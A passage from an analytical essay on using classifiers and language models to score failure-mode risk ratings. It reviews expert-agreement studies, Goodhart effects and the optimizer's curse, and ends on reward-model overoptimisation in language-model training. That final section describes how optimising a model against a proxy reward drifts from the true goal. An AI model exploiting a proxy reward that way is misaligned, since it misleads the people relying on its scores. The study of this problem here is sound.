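A model trained on past scores should do well where experts' errors are mostly random. Common defects at CLAAS seem like a good example, since the alternative there was a single engineer working through many claims.

A model trained on past scores should help less with ratings on which experts already agree. At the proton therapy centre in Singapore, the physicists differed much more about occurrence and detection than about severity. A model could remove some of the scatter in the occurrence and detection ratings. It would have little to remove from the severity ratings, where the main danger is that all the experts make the same mistake.

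The advantage may also disappear when the alternative is a group. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists and got a correlation of .35, higher than that of the typical individual or the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average had a correlation of .33. An FMEA team that talks until everyone agrees differs from 29 people judging separately, since one confident colleague can sway the rest. Still, a firm that replaces a team with a model may gain less than it would by replacing a lone engineer.

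Dawes found that simple formulas work when a higher value of each input points towards the same outcome regardless of the other inputs. Repair time and the number of affected machines probably behave like this, but many hazards do not. For example, an unplugged pinch sensor is harmless on a window that nobody can close automatically and potentially fatal on one that closes by itself. A modern classifier can represent such combinations, but it needs examples of them. An engineer who reads the claim may also notice a decisive fact that the database has no field for.

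None of these studies shows that bootstrapping works for rare disasters. About half of Goldberg's patients were psychotic, so the formulas had hundreds of examples of each diagnosis. Correlation also measures performance over all cases together, so it hardly changes if a model always misses the one-in-a-thousand cases that a safety analysis is largely meant to find.

### The harvester models

Sader and colleagues published enough detail about the CLAAS models to show what happens to the rare cases. They discarded 46 of the 1,532 claims because essential details, such as a description, were missing. The table shows how many of the remaining 1,486 received each rating:

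| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 182 | 454 | 167 | 291 | 218 | 81 | 91 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Occurrence | 267 | 199 | 424 | 204 | 128 | 203 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 23 |
| Impact | 866 | 511 | 109 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Because Google's tool needed at least 50 examples of each rating, the researchers dropped the two claims with a severity of 9 from the severity model's data and the 61 claims with an occurrence of 7 or more from the occurrence model's data. A classifier cannot output a rating that is missing from its training data, so the models can give at most 7 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 3 for impact. The highest score they can produce is 7 × 6 × 3 = 126.

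This maximum is well below the 8D threshold of 160, so the models alone can never trigger the procedure, however bad a defect is. The firm treats scores between 100 and 160 as high priority, but only three combinations of the models' possible ratings exceed 100. The two imagined engineers disagreed over whether a claim deserved 140 or 160, and the models can't produce either score.

The limit may have done the firm little harm in the year the data cover. The researchers' plot of the actual scores runs only to 160, so few if any claims would have gone to 8D because of their score. But data from a year with so few high scores are a poor basis for a system that has to recognise a bad year.

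The reported accuracy looks good at first. The tool gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a rating only if its confidence was at least 0.5:

| Model | Test claims | Claims with a confident rating | Confident and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 141 | 103 | 96 |
| Occurrence | 156 | 121 | 106 |
| Impact | 131 | 129 | 116 |

Precision is the share of confident ratings that are correct, which for severity is 96 out of 103, or 93.2%. Recall is the share of all test claims that receive a confident and correct rating, which for severity is 96 out of 141, or 68.1%. The review by Younus and colleagues reports both precision and recall as between 86.6% and 93.2%, but in the original paper only precision falls in that range, and recall is as low as 67.9%. The final score also depends on all three ratings being right. If the three models made their mistakes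 independently, about 41% of claims would get three confident and correct ratings.

For safety, it matters more which claims the severity model gets wrong. Its best guess was right for about 95% of the test claims with a severity of 1. Of those with a severity of 7, it rated 67% correctly, 22% as a 3 and 11% as a 5. These percentages fit a group of only nine claims, with six rated correctly and three too low, so the true error rate could be quite different. But any wrong rating for these claims can only be too low, because 7 is the highest rating the model can produce. If a claim deserves 7 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 3 for impact, rating its severity as 3 cuts its score from 126 to 54 and its priority from high to medium.

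Sader and colleagues point out that a rating one step too high is tolerable, since it only moves a claim up the queue. They say less about ratings that are too low, which are common. A third of the test claims with a severity of 5 also received a lower rating, and most of these got a 2.

The researchers also compared the predicted and actual scores for the whole dataset. The mean absolute error was 3.86 points, which is small on a scale of 300. The root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 12.76. A gap this large usually means that most predictions are nearly right and a few are far off. The comparison makes the model look more accurate than it would on new claims, because about nine tenths of the claims had been in the training data.

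The large misses are among the high scores, as one would expect. The researchers acknowledge that the models predict too few scores above 80, and they attribute this to a shortage of training examples with high severity and occurrence, which is very likely correct. They suggest three remedies, and the counts in the first table allow a rough check of each.

One option is to wait for more data. At two claims a year with a severity of 9, the firm would need 25 years to collect 50. Collecting enough data on occurrence would take less time, about two years for a rating of 10 and five for an 8. But CLAAS defines occurrence as the number of times a problem has come up in a given period, so software could count it from the records without a trained model.

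Another suggestion is to shorten the scales from ten points to five. If CLAAS merged neighbouring ratings, severities of 7 and 8 would form a class with 91 claims, but 9 and 10 would form a class with still only two. The top two occurrence classes would have 38 and 23. These last three classes would remain below the tool's minimum, so the shorter scale would probably raise overall accuracy without bringing back the cases that matter most.

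The most useful proposal is to run the models alongside the manual process for a while and have an expert engineer compare the results. An expert would soon notice that a dangerous defect had scored 54, and the corrected ratings could then go into the next round of training. But experienced engineers at the same firm produced the original labels, and a reviewer with the same blind spots would approve ratings that reflect them.

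### Rare severe classes in later systems

Standard ways to deal with a rare class include repeating its examples in the training data, creating artificial ones, and making mistakes on that class count for more during training. These methods stop a model from ignoring the class, but they add no new facts about it, and copying an example also copies any bias in its label. If CLAAS had copied each claim with a severity of 9 twenty-five times, the tool would have accepted the class but learned to recognise only two particular defects.

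Artificial examples have a similar limit. *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models to Classify Aviation Safety Occurrences* (2025) compares models with and without SMOTE, a method that creates new examples by blending real ones with their nearest neighbours. The study tried SMOTE with one neighbour and with five, and sensibly left the test data unchanged. Its two classes split 60 to 40, so neither was rare. With five neighbours, SMOTE needs at least six real examples of a class, and CLAAS had two.

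Systems built since then to score failure modes have mostly aimed at higher overall accuracy. The WEKA method in *Risk assessment in machine learning enhanced failure mode and effects analysis* raised the share of correct classifications from the earlier model's 77.47% to 90.09% on data about a submersible pump. But overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on the rarest class falls. If 2% of cases are severe, a model that misses all of them can still classify 98% of cases correctly.

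Some of the datasets are also much smaller than CLAAS's. Wiangkham and Vongvit (2026) used 50 past failure modes from light-bulb production, as many as Google's tool required for a single class. They trained a model to predict the RPN from severity, occurrence and detection. If the RPN is the usual product of the three, a spreadsheet can calculate it exactly, and a model that predicts it well has only learned to reproduce that multiplication. The uncertainty is in the three ratings, which the model takes from the experts.

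Raffak, Lakhouili and Mansouri (2024) allow for doubt about the ratings in *Risk Management and Assessment Hybrid Framework for Business Process Reengineering Projects*. Working with a car parts supplier, they added the cost and duration of a breakdown to the three usual ratings. Their method varies the experts' estimates by set percentages and then calculates a risk score. A neural network then predicts the scores of processes that have changed. Varying the estimates shows how much scatter could change the ranking, but it would not reveal a hazard that every expert had rated three points too low.

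The most encouraging result for rare classes comes from a related task, finding the names of parts and types of damage in maintenance records. Younus and colleagues describe a system for this by Payette and others. It learned from 50,000 annotated records, and its developers took specific steps to improve recognition of the less common categories. But recognising the word "corrosion" is easier than judging how much harm the corrosion could do, and few firms have 50,000 rated failure modes.

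Another approach avoids past scores. Huang, Chen and Zhong (2026), in *Data and Prior Knowledge Driven FMEA Severity Assessment via Deep Attention Networks*, rate the severity of a fault in a power-station fan motor by its temperature. Their neural network takes four and a half minutes of readings from six sensors and predicts the next reading. Fixed limits then turn the prediction into a severity from 1 to 5. Any prediction above the 90 °C alarm limit is a 5, even if the motor has never been that hot.

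Basing severity on temperature narrows its meaning. The temperature shows how far a fault has developed, whereas an FMEA severity rating concerns what would happen if the part failed, including who might get hurt. The lower limits are also imperfect proxies. Huang and colleagues set the boundary between 1 and 2 at the third quartile of the recorded temperatures, so about a quarter of the readings count as at least a mild fault even in a month when nothing is wrong.

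## How closely language models match expert risk ratings

Unlike a classifier trained on a firm's archive, a general language model rates failure modes without having learned that firm's scores. Since 2023, several groups have tested how closely these ratings match an expert's, and their results range from almost perfect agreement to practically none.

### Driving situations rated from QM to D

The largest test concerns HARA, the automotive procedure that assigns an integrity level. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 cases from the records of industrial safety projects. All involve the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that the driver did not ask for, but they differ in the manoeuvre, the road layout, the weather, the speeds, and who or what is nearby. Certified engineers had rated each case in workshops for exposure (how often a car is in that situation),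 severity and controllability (whether people could still avoid the harm). Two engineers then reviewed every case for the benchmark. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

The researchers tested nine models on 1,000 of these cases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each prompt contained three similar cases with the experts' answers. In one version the model answered directly, and in the other it first wrote out its reasoning. A fixed table then converted the model's three ratings into an ASIL, so every wrong level came from a misjudged rating.

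The main measure is macro-F1. It starts with an F1 score for each level, which combines the model's precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) on the cases at that level:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Suppose experts put 70 cases at QM, 15 at A, 10 at B and 5 at C, and a model puts all 100 at QM. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for QM and 0 for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is 0.21.

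GPT-5.5, answering directly, had the best macro-F1 for the ASIL, 0.261, and gave 41.5% of the cases the right level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which were not tested, so 0.261 doesn't show how well a language model could do.

Across the nine models, written reasoning raised the share of A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. For C, the highest level in the dataset, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A manufacturer who trusted those ratings would skip safety work that the experts thought necessary.

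Overall accuracy nevertheless rose for at least six of the nine models. This is probably because the labels are heavily skewed towards QM, so a model that answers QM more often gets more of the common cases right but misses more of the dangerous ones. A version of Qwen3.5 using written reasoning had the highest accuracy, 53.3%, but its macro-F1 was slightly below GPT-5.5's.

An appendix compares the models with a short program of fixed rules. The program gives the maximum severity rating if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise rates severity by the difference in speed. It starts with a high exposure rating and lowers it by one step in bad weather or poor visibility. It rates a case as hard to control only if there is no driver or the other road user is closer than a safe distance. These crude rules reached a macro-F1 of 0.171 for the ASIL, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations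 of model and prompt. One of the five was GPT-5.5 with written reasoning, at 0.122, although the same model ranked first with a different prompt. The program also beat 12 of the 18 combinations on severity and 13 on controllability, but none on exposure.

Wu and colleagues also examined individual errors and found that many came from the controllability ratings. In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h towards a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead, about three seconds away at that speed. The experts rated the case B because they thought a driver could usually still prevent the collision, but the model rated it as barely controllable, which made it a D. The false QMs err in the opposite direction, so raising or lowering all of a model's ratings by a fixed amount would not correct both kinds of error.

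The models' other common fault was leaving out context. When answering directly, all nine named the people at risk almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but none scored above 0.2 for describing how the accident would unfold. In the paper's example, the experts describe a downhill road and the model describes a straight one. The accompanying scenario doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks over information it wasn't given.

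### Seventy-nine failures in radiotherapy

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) compared models and experts on ordinary FMEA ratings, which use different scales from HARA. The team studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, software from a cancer centre in Houston that outlines organs on a patient's scan and plans the radiation treatment. Each team member asked a language model of their choice (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or one of two open models) how the process could fail and how to rate each failure. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team removed 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that two earlier expert analyses of the software had not listed. The team then agreed on its own ratings without reviewing those from the models.

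| Average rating | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models rated the failures as harder to catch than the experts did, which the paper calls "lower detectability". The models' average rating was 1.8 times the experts' for severity and 1.9 times for detection, so the two account about equally for the gap in RPN.

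Some of the gap comes from how the researchers handled duplicates. If two models suggested the same failure with different RPNs, the researchers kept the higher one to avoid underestimating the risk. For example, they would record RPNs of 60 and 140 as 140, although the average is 100. No such rule raised the experts' ratings. With 67 duplicates among 190 suggestions, the effect could be considerable.

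The models also ranked the failure modes differently from the experts. Nair and colleagues measured this with a concordance index, which is based on how often the models and experts ranked the same failure mode higher in pairs to which the experts gave different RPNs. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.5. Nair and colleagues call the result of 0.53 modest agreement, but with only 79 failure modes, it is too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance.

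The study's design probably made agreement look worse than it would be for a single model. The 79 ratings came from several models and from prompts that each person wrote differently, so a failure could rank high just because it came from a model that rates everything severely. The rule about duplicates also raised only those failures that came from more than one model. Because the team had removed every failure that appeared in the earlier analyses, the list probably lacked the obvious dangers that a model and an expert would most easily agree on.

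The models found failures that the experts considered important. Only three of the 79 failures exceeded a risk priority number (RPN) of 125 on the experts' ratings, and all three involved unclear responsibility. The highest-rated failure, with an RPN of 360, was a clinic skipping its manual checks because the staff assume that the software has already done them.

### A shifted scale and a changed order

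If a model gives every failure mode twice the expert's risk priority number (RPN), the order stays the same, and a team that uses a fixed threshold can double it to compensate. Errors in the order are harder to correct, because changing the threshold doesn't move the right failure mode to the top.

With RPNs, a shift in the ratings can itself change the order. In Nair's study, the models' ratings were about three points higher than the experts' for both severity and detection. The table applies exactly that shift to two invented failure modes:

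| Failure mode | Expert's S-O-D | Expert's RPN | Shifted S-O-D | Shifted RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 2-6-2 | 24 | 5-6-5 | 150 |
| Rare and serious | 6-2-3 | 36 | 9-2-6 | 108 |

The severity, occurrence and detection ratings each keep their order, but the RPNs swap places. The mild failure's RPN now also exceeds 125. A uniform shift alone would still be very unlikely to lower the agreement to 0.53, since most pairs of failure modes would keep their order.

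A cybersecurity test comes closer to a pure shift, in which the models' ratings differ from the experts' by a constant amount. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) wrote a fictional supplier's answers to 18 security questions. Fifty professionals and five language models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the professionals' averaged 3.60, but the two groups' average ratings for each answer had a correlation of 0.81. Both groups gave their highest ratings to the same five answers.

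The two rankings differed more further down the list. The supplier's nearly complete inventory of its hardware tied for sixth among the professionals and came second to last among the models. The professionals also disagreed with each other. Their ratings of a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, more than the gap between the two groups' averages, so some of them were probably closer to the models than to their colleagues.

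A model's ratings can also match experts' ratings on average but rank the cases very differently. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), GPT-5.2 and human experts scored reports of side effects with the Naranjo questionnaire, which rates how likely it is that a drug caused the problem. Their average totals were similar, but their totals for individual reports were almost unrelated. On a question about timing, the experts nearly always gave 0 points because the reports lacked dates, while GPT-5.2 often gave 2 based on context.

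| Test | Models' average | Experts' average | Agreement case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, RPN | 110 | 36 | Concordance index 0.53 (chance is 0.5) |
| Pinto and colleagues, risk from 0 to 10 | 1.94 | 3.60 | Correlation 0.81 (chance is 0) |
| *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, total score | 2.88 | 2.51 | Correlation 0.08 (chance is 0) |

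The models rated risks higher than the experts did in radiotherapy and lower in cybersecurity, so one correction would not work in every field. A firm would have to measure the difference between model and expert ratings on its own cases, and check separately whether the model ranks failure modes in the same order as the experts.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities of language models, uses a language model as a judge and compares its scores with those of three experts. The difference between the model's scores and the experts' varied with the severity of the case, so the paper relies on the order of the scores rather than their absolute values.

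### Why the results differ

The most favourable results for standard FMEA ratings come from car electronics. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, gave language models architecture diagrams of automotive systems and had them produce complete worksheets. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and 70% to 90% accurate on severity, occurrence and detection, when compared with a reference that experienced safety engineers had validated. If errors in the three ratings were independent, all three would be right for 34% to 73% of failure modes.

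The match was much worse for consumer products. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, had ChatGPT 3.5 write FMEAs for everyday products such as hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers. Thirteen product-safety professionals supplied 24 reviews. In 79% of the reviews, they rated the completeness of the failure mode list good or better, but 54% of their verdicts on the severity ratings were "poor" or "fair", as were 70% of those on likelihood and 65% of those on detection. One reviewer wrote that the ratings "seem too severe and too common". Another thought a severity of 5 was too low for a dehumidifier that could flood a house.

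Both studies found that models are better at identifying what is in a system, or what could go wrong with it, than at rating the danger. Identifying these things requires only general knowledge about similar products. An occurrence rating depends on how often a specific design fails in a specific factory, and a detection rating depends on the checks that the factory runs. If the prompt doesn't include those facts, a model has to guess, and an outside expert might do little better.

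Even specialists find occurrence and detection ratings hard to transfer between hospitals. Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, combined ten analyses into a shared database of 419 failure modes. It shows severity ratings but hides the occurrence and detection ratings, because there were too few of them and they were too inconsistent to compare hospitals.

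Where the correct answers come from also matters. *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) tested six models on assigning the required performance level, a grade from *a* to *e* for the safety controls of industrial machines. The standard derives the grade from three two-way choices: slight or serious injury, rare or frequent exposure, and whether a worker could avoid the harm. When the prompt contained the rules and described hazards in the standard's wording, the models were almost perfectly accurate. Each of those choices is much coarser than a rating from 1 to 10. In SAFARI, software already applied the final table, and the models failed on the earlier judgements.

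The results also depend on how the researchers counted a match. On a ten-point scale, exact agreement is a much harder test than agreement within one point. Macro-F1 treats a B rated as A the same as a B rated as QM, although the second mistake removes far more safety work. Collier's reviewers gave opinions of ChatGPT's ratings instead of producing their own for comparison. They knew the ratings had come from ChatGPT, which may have made some of them stricter and others more lenient.

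The same kind of score can measure different things in different tests. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) had four models analyse a chemical plant from its piping diagram, and all four reached an F1 above 86%. That F1 measures how closely the models' worksheets resembled an expert's, so it isn't comparable with SAFARI's 0.261. The study assessed separately whether the accident scenarios were valid. Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. In the side-effect study, GPT-5.2 and the experts agreed on every case for three of the questions because the reports contained nothing relevant, so every answer was 0.

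The prompt seems to matter as much as the choice of model. In the machinery study, free step-by-step reasoning made the results less stable and pushed ratings too high. In SAFARI it pushed many ratings down to QM. An engineer therefore can't assume that asking for an explanation will make a rating more careful, or predict whether it will raise or lower the rating. Collier and colleagues tried several standard prompting techniques on ChatGPT 3.5, and the main weaknesses remained, though that model is now very old.

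### What agreement with experts can show

Close agreement is useful evidence that a model could stand in for the experts on similar cases, probably faster and at a lower cost. How close it can get depends partly on how well the experts agree with each other. *FUSE* treats the agreement among its experts as a ceiling for its automated judge, but this ceiling is slightly too low. Suppose that any two experts' ratings correlate at 0.6 because each expert adds independent random errors to the same underlying view. A model that always gave the shared view would correlate at √0.6, or about 0.77, with a single expert, and at about 0.90 with the average of three experts, because averaging removes some of their errors. Developers who test a model against one expert's worksheet will therefore underestimate how well it matches the experts' shared view.

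Disagreement among experts probably explains little of the poor performance in SAFARI, where the two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations. However, they were checking ratings from earlier workshops, and might have agreed less if they had rated everything from scratch.

A model that matched the experts perfectly would share their label bias, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Half of the 79 radiotherapy failures were software errors, and the team that rated them included software developers, some of whom had worked on the planning software for years. They may have underrated faults in their own product, much as therapists in the North Carolina clinic rated failures in their own steps lower than the physicists did. The models may equally have overrated the risks, perhaps by rating the worst outcome where the experts rated a typical one. When Nair and colleagues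 showed the ten highest-rated failures to two groups of users in South Africa, both groups found the top risks credible but said their own checks made these failures less likely. The right rating may therefore differ between hospitals. Most of these failures had not yet happened at either site.

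## What happens when designs and worksheets are adjusted to lower the score

In the tests described so far, nobody had a reason to change a design or a worksheet entry to get a lower rating. Engineers do have a reason once the rating determines which parts need a redesign and which suppliers must add an inspection. They can lower it by making the product safer, but also by finding a design whose risk the model underrates or by rewording the entry.

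### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy weakens its link to the goal. The effects often occur together. The examples below are invented and set in the factory that fits electric windows into car doors.

Regressional Goodhart means that selecting for a good score also selects for errors that make the score better. Suppose a designer draws ten brackets for the window motor and picks the one with the lowest score. That bracket is probably stronger than average, but the model has probably also underrated its risk. This happens whenever a score contains error, even if the error is random and nobody is trying to cheat.

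In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the design into a range where the old relationship between score and risk no longer holds. In the factory's records, thicker rubber seals let in less water, but all of those seals were between 3 and 6 mm thick. Design software that minimises the model's score chooses a 12 mm seal. The motor can't close the window against it, and the car leaks badly. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The model may have learned too simple a relationship, such as a straight line when the real relationship is a curve, or the system may work differently beyond some point, as the window does here.

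Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the score, or something correlated with it, in a way that breaks the connection between the score and the actual risk. In the factory's old worksheets, failure modes with long lists of checks rarely reached the customer, because careful engineers both designed good inspections and described them fully. A manager therefore requires at least three checks in every entry. The lists get longer and the model's detection ratings improve, but the inspections stay the same.

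Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A supplier who must pay for a new test station if a failure mode scores above 100 has a similar incentive to produce a lower score. A supplier with access to the car maker's ranking model can also score fifty motors privately and offer only the cheap ones whose risk the model underestimates. The car maker then picks the one with the lowest score and believes it has chosen the safest motor.

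### Picking the lowest of many scores

The size of the regressional effect is easy to calculate. Let *t* be the true risk of a design on a logarithmic scale, relative to the average design, and let ε be the model's error. The score is *s* = *t* + ε. Suppose that *t* and ε are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The expected true risk of a design with score *s* is then

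E[*t* | *s*] = *s* · Var(*t*) / (Var(*t*) + Var(ε)) = *s*/2.

Half of the variation in scores comes from real differences in risk, so half of any unusually low score is real on average.

Suppose a team compares ten designs and picks the one with the lowest score. The lowest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 below the mean. The variances of *t* and ε add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the lowest score averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 units below the mean. The true risk of that design averages 1.09 units below the mean. If one unit stands for a doubling of risk, the design typically looks about four and a half times safer than average but is about twice as safe.

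| Designs compared | How much safer the winner looks | How much safer it is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Choosing by score helps here. With a perfect model, the team would have found a design 1.54 units safer than average, and the flawed model achieves about 70% of that improvement. The danger is in believing the score itself, and the gap between the two columns widens as the team compares more designs.

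Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options have the same true value and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option then looks 0.85 better than it is, on average. The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option is more likely to have the best estimate. However, it weakens more slowly than the paper first reported, because the simulation contained an error. For neighbouring options one standard deviation apart, a 2007 correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

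The example with three equal options also applies when an engineer rewords a worksheet entry. Three descriptions of the same bracket have the same real risk, so choosing the one with the lowest score lowers the score without reducing the risk. With thirty descriptions, the lowest score is about two standard deviations below the average. If rewording typically moves a language model's RPN by 20 points, choosing the lowest score reduces the RPN by about 41 points for an unchanged bracket.

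Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which pull it towards what is typical for options of that kind. In the calculation above, this means halving every score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat because it can be corrected this way. Halving every score doesn't change their order, so the team still chooses the same design, but it can better judge whether that design is safe enough.

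The order can change when the model is less reliable for some designs than for others. Suppose design A scores −2.0 with an error variance of 0.25, and design B scores −2.5 with an error variance of 1. The formula gives expected true risks of −1.6 for A and −1.25 for B, so A is the better choice despite its worse score. A firm can make this adjustment only if it knows how large the model's errors are for each type of design.

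The same arithmetic applies to the failure modes within one worksheet. Those at the top are on average less risky than they look, so the team does some unnecessary work. The error is worse at the bottom, where failure modes are on average riskier than they look and the team does nothing about them.

Regression to the mean also affects the re-rating that follows an action. If an expert scores a failure mode 3 units above average, its expected true risk is 1.5 units above average. A second expert with independent errors would score it about 1.5 units above average, even if the action had achieved nothing. A ranking model, by contrast, repeats its error as long as its inputs stay the same. Its score falls only when somebody changes the entry, so it matters whether the engineer changed the product or only the text.

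### When selecting harder makes things worse

With normally distributed errors, a longer search always finds a safer design on average, but this is no longer true if the model occasionally makes an enormous error. Suppose it misreads one design in a thousand, perhaps because a field is blank, and scores it far below all the others regardless of its real risk. If the pool contains a misread design, the search selects it, even though its real risk is only average.

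| Designs compared | Chance that a misread design wins | How much safer the winner is on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |

If a model occasionally misreads a design and scores it too low, a team that compares ten designs will hardly notice. But software that searches ten thousand designs for the lowest score will almost certainly choose a misread one, and its choice will be no better than a design picked at random.

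*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a general version of this. The measure is *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the true goal (here, safety) and ξ is an independent error. How *G* changes among the options with the highest *M* depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how quickly large errors become rare. With normal errors, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the selected options shrinks very slowly towards zero as selection becomes stricter, and *G* keeps rising. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, *G* rises and then levels off.

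Power-law errors are worse. Their probability density falls only as *x*^−β, so very large errors remain possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal that is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and a high threshold *m*. Among options with goal value *g* that pass the threshold, the average measure is

*m* + (*m* − *g*)/(β − 2).

Options with smaller *g* tend to overshoot the threshold by more, because they need a larger error to reach it and, under a power law, the expected overshoot grows with the error needed. The options with the very best scores are therefore worse on average than those that only just pass. As the threshold rises, the average goal value of the selected options first improves, then falls sharply and ends up at the average for unselected options, as in the last row of the table.

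For such errors, the paper suggests a rough limit on how selective to be. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, selecting a share of the options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire. For a correlation of 0.9, the limit is just under half. For 0.99 it is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, far above that of any ranking model discussed above.

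A simulation in the same paper shows that a good correlation can mislead. It models a recommendation algorithm with one adjustable setting, and the measure underestimates how easily users become addicted to what they see. Over 100,000 random settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting that scored best on the measure had a goal value of only 986, when the best achievable goal value was 56,539.

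There are good reasons not to apply the power-law result directly to FMEA. If the goal itself has a heavier tail than the error, very high scores mostly reflect real quality, and the measure stays excellent. Even when the error has the heavier tail, the harm can start only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, with a very accurate measure, it began only when about one option in four million was selected. An RPN also can't go below 1 or above 1,000, so the model's score can't be wildly low.

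The last point is less reassuring than it seems, because the harm has no such limit. If a design with an RPN of 40 can kill many people, the error in its score is as large as the disaster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar remark about measures without long tails, and although they admit it is speculative, it seems right for a safety analysis. The main danger is that the model sometimes gives a very dangerous design an ordinary low score, because a search for low scores will find such designs if they exist.

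The assumption that the error is independent of the goal is questionable here, because ranking models probably make their largest mistakes on the most dangerous cases, which are rare or missing in the training data, as at CLAAS. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and study two cases.

In the first case, goal and error are both normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, and the goal varies more than the error. As the threshold *m* rises, the expected goal approaches

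*m* (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

The goal therefore keeps improving, although its correlation with the measure among the selected options goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. In the formula, the optimizer's curse disappears when *c* = −*b*, because the fraction then equals 1 and the winner is as good as it looks. This happens when the model already pulls uncertain predictions towards the average by the right amount, as least-squares training does when the labels are correct. If the labels are past expert scores, the model is calibrated to the experts' opinions, and the gap between those opinions and the real risk remains.

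In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed, the goal can't fall below zero, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. As selection gets stronger, the goal falls to its minimum, whereas with independent errors it would only return to its average. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is one constructed example, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built another in which the outcome becomes infinitely bad. Such examples prove that strong selection can pick the worst designs, but they don't show how often this happens.

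### Measurements on language models

The best measurements of overoptimisation come from the training of language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. A ranking model also learns from past human judgements and is then optimised against, but people try to lower its risk score rather than raise it.

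Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to raise that score.

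They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that shows how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it is 1.4 for the best of ten and 5.9 for the best of a thousand. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

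Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

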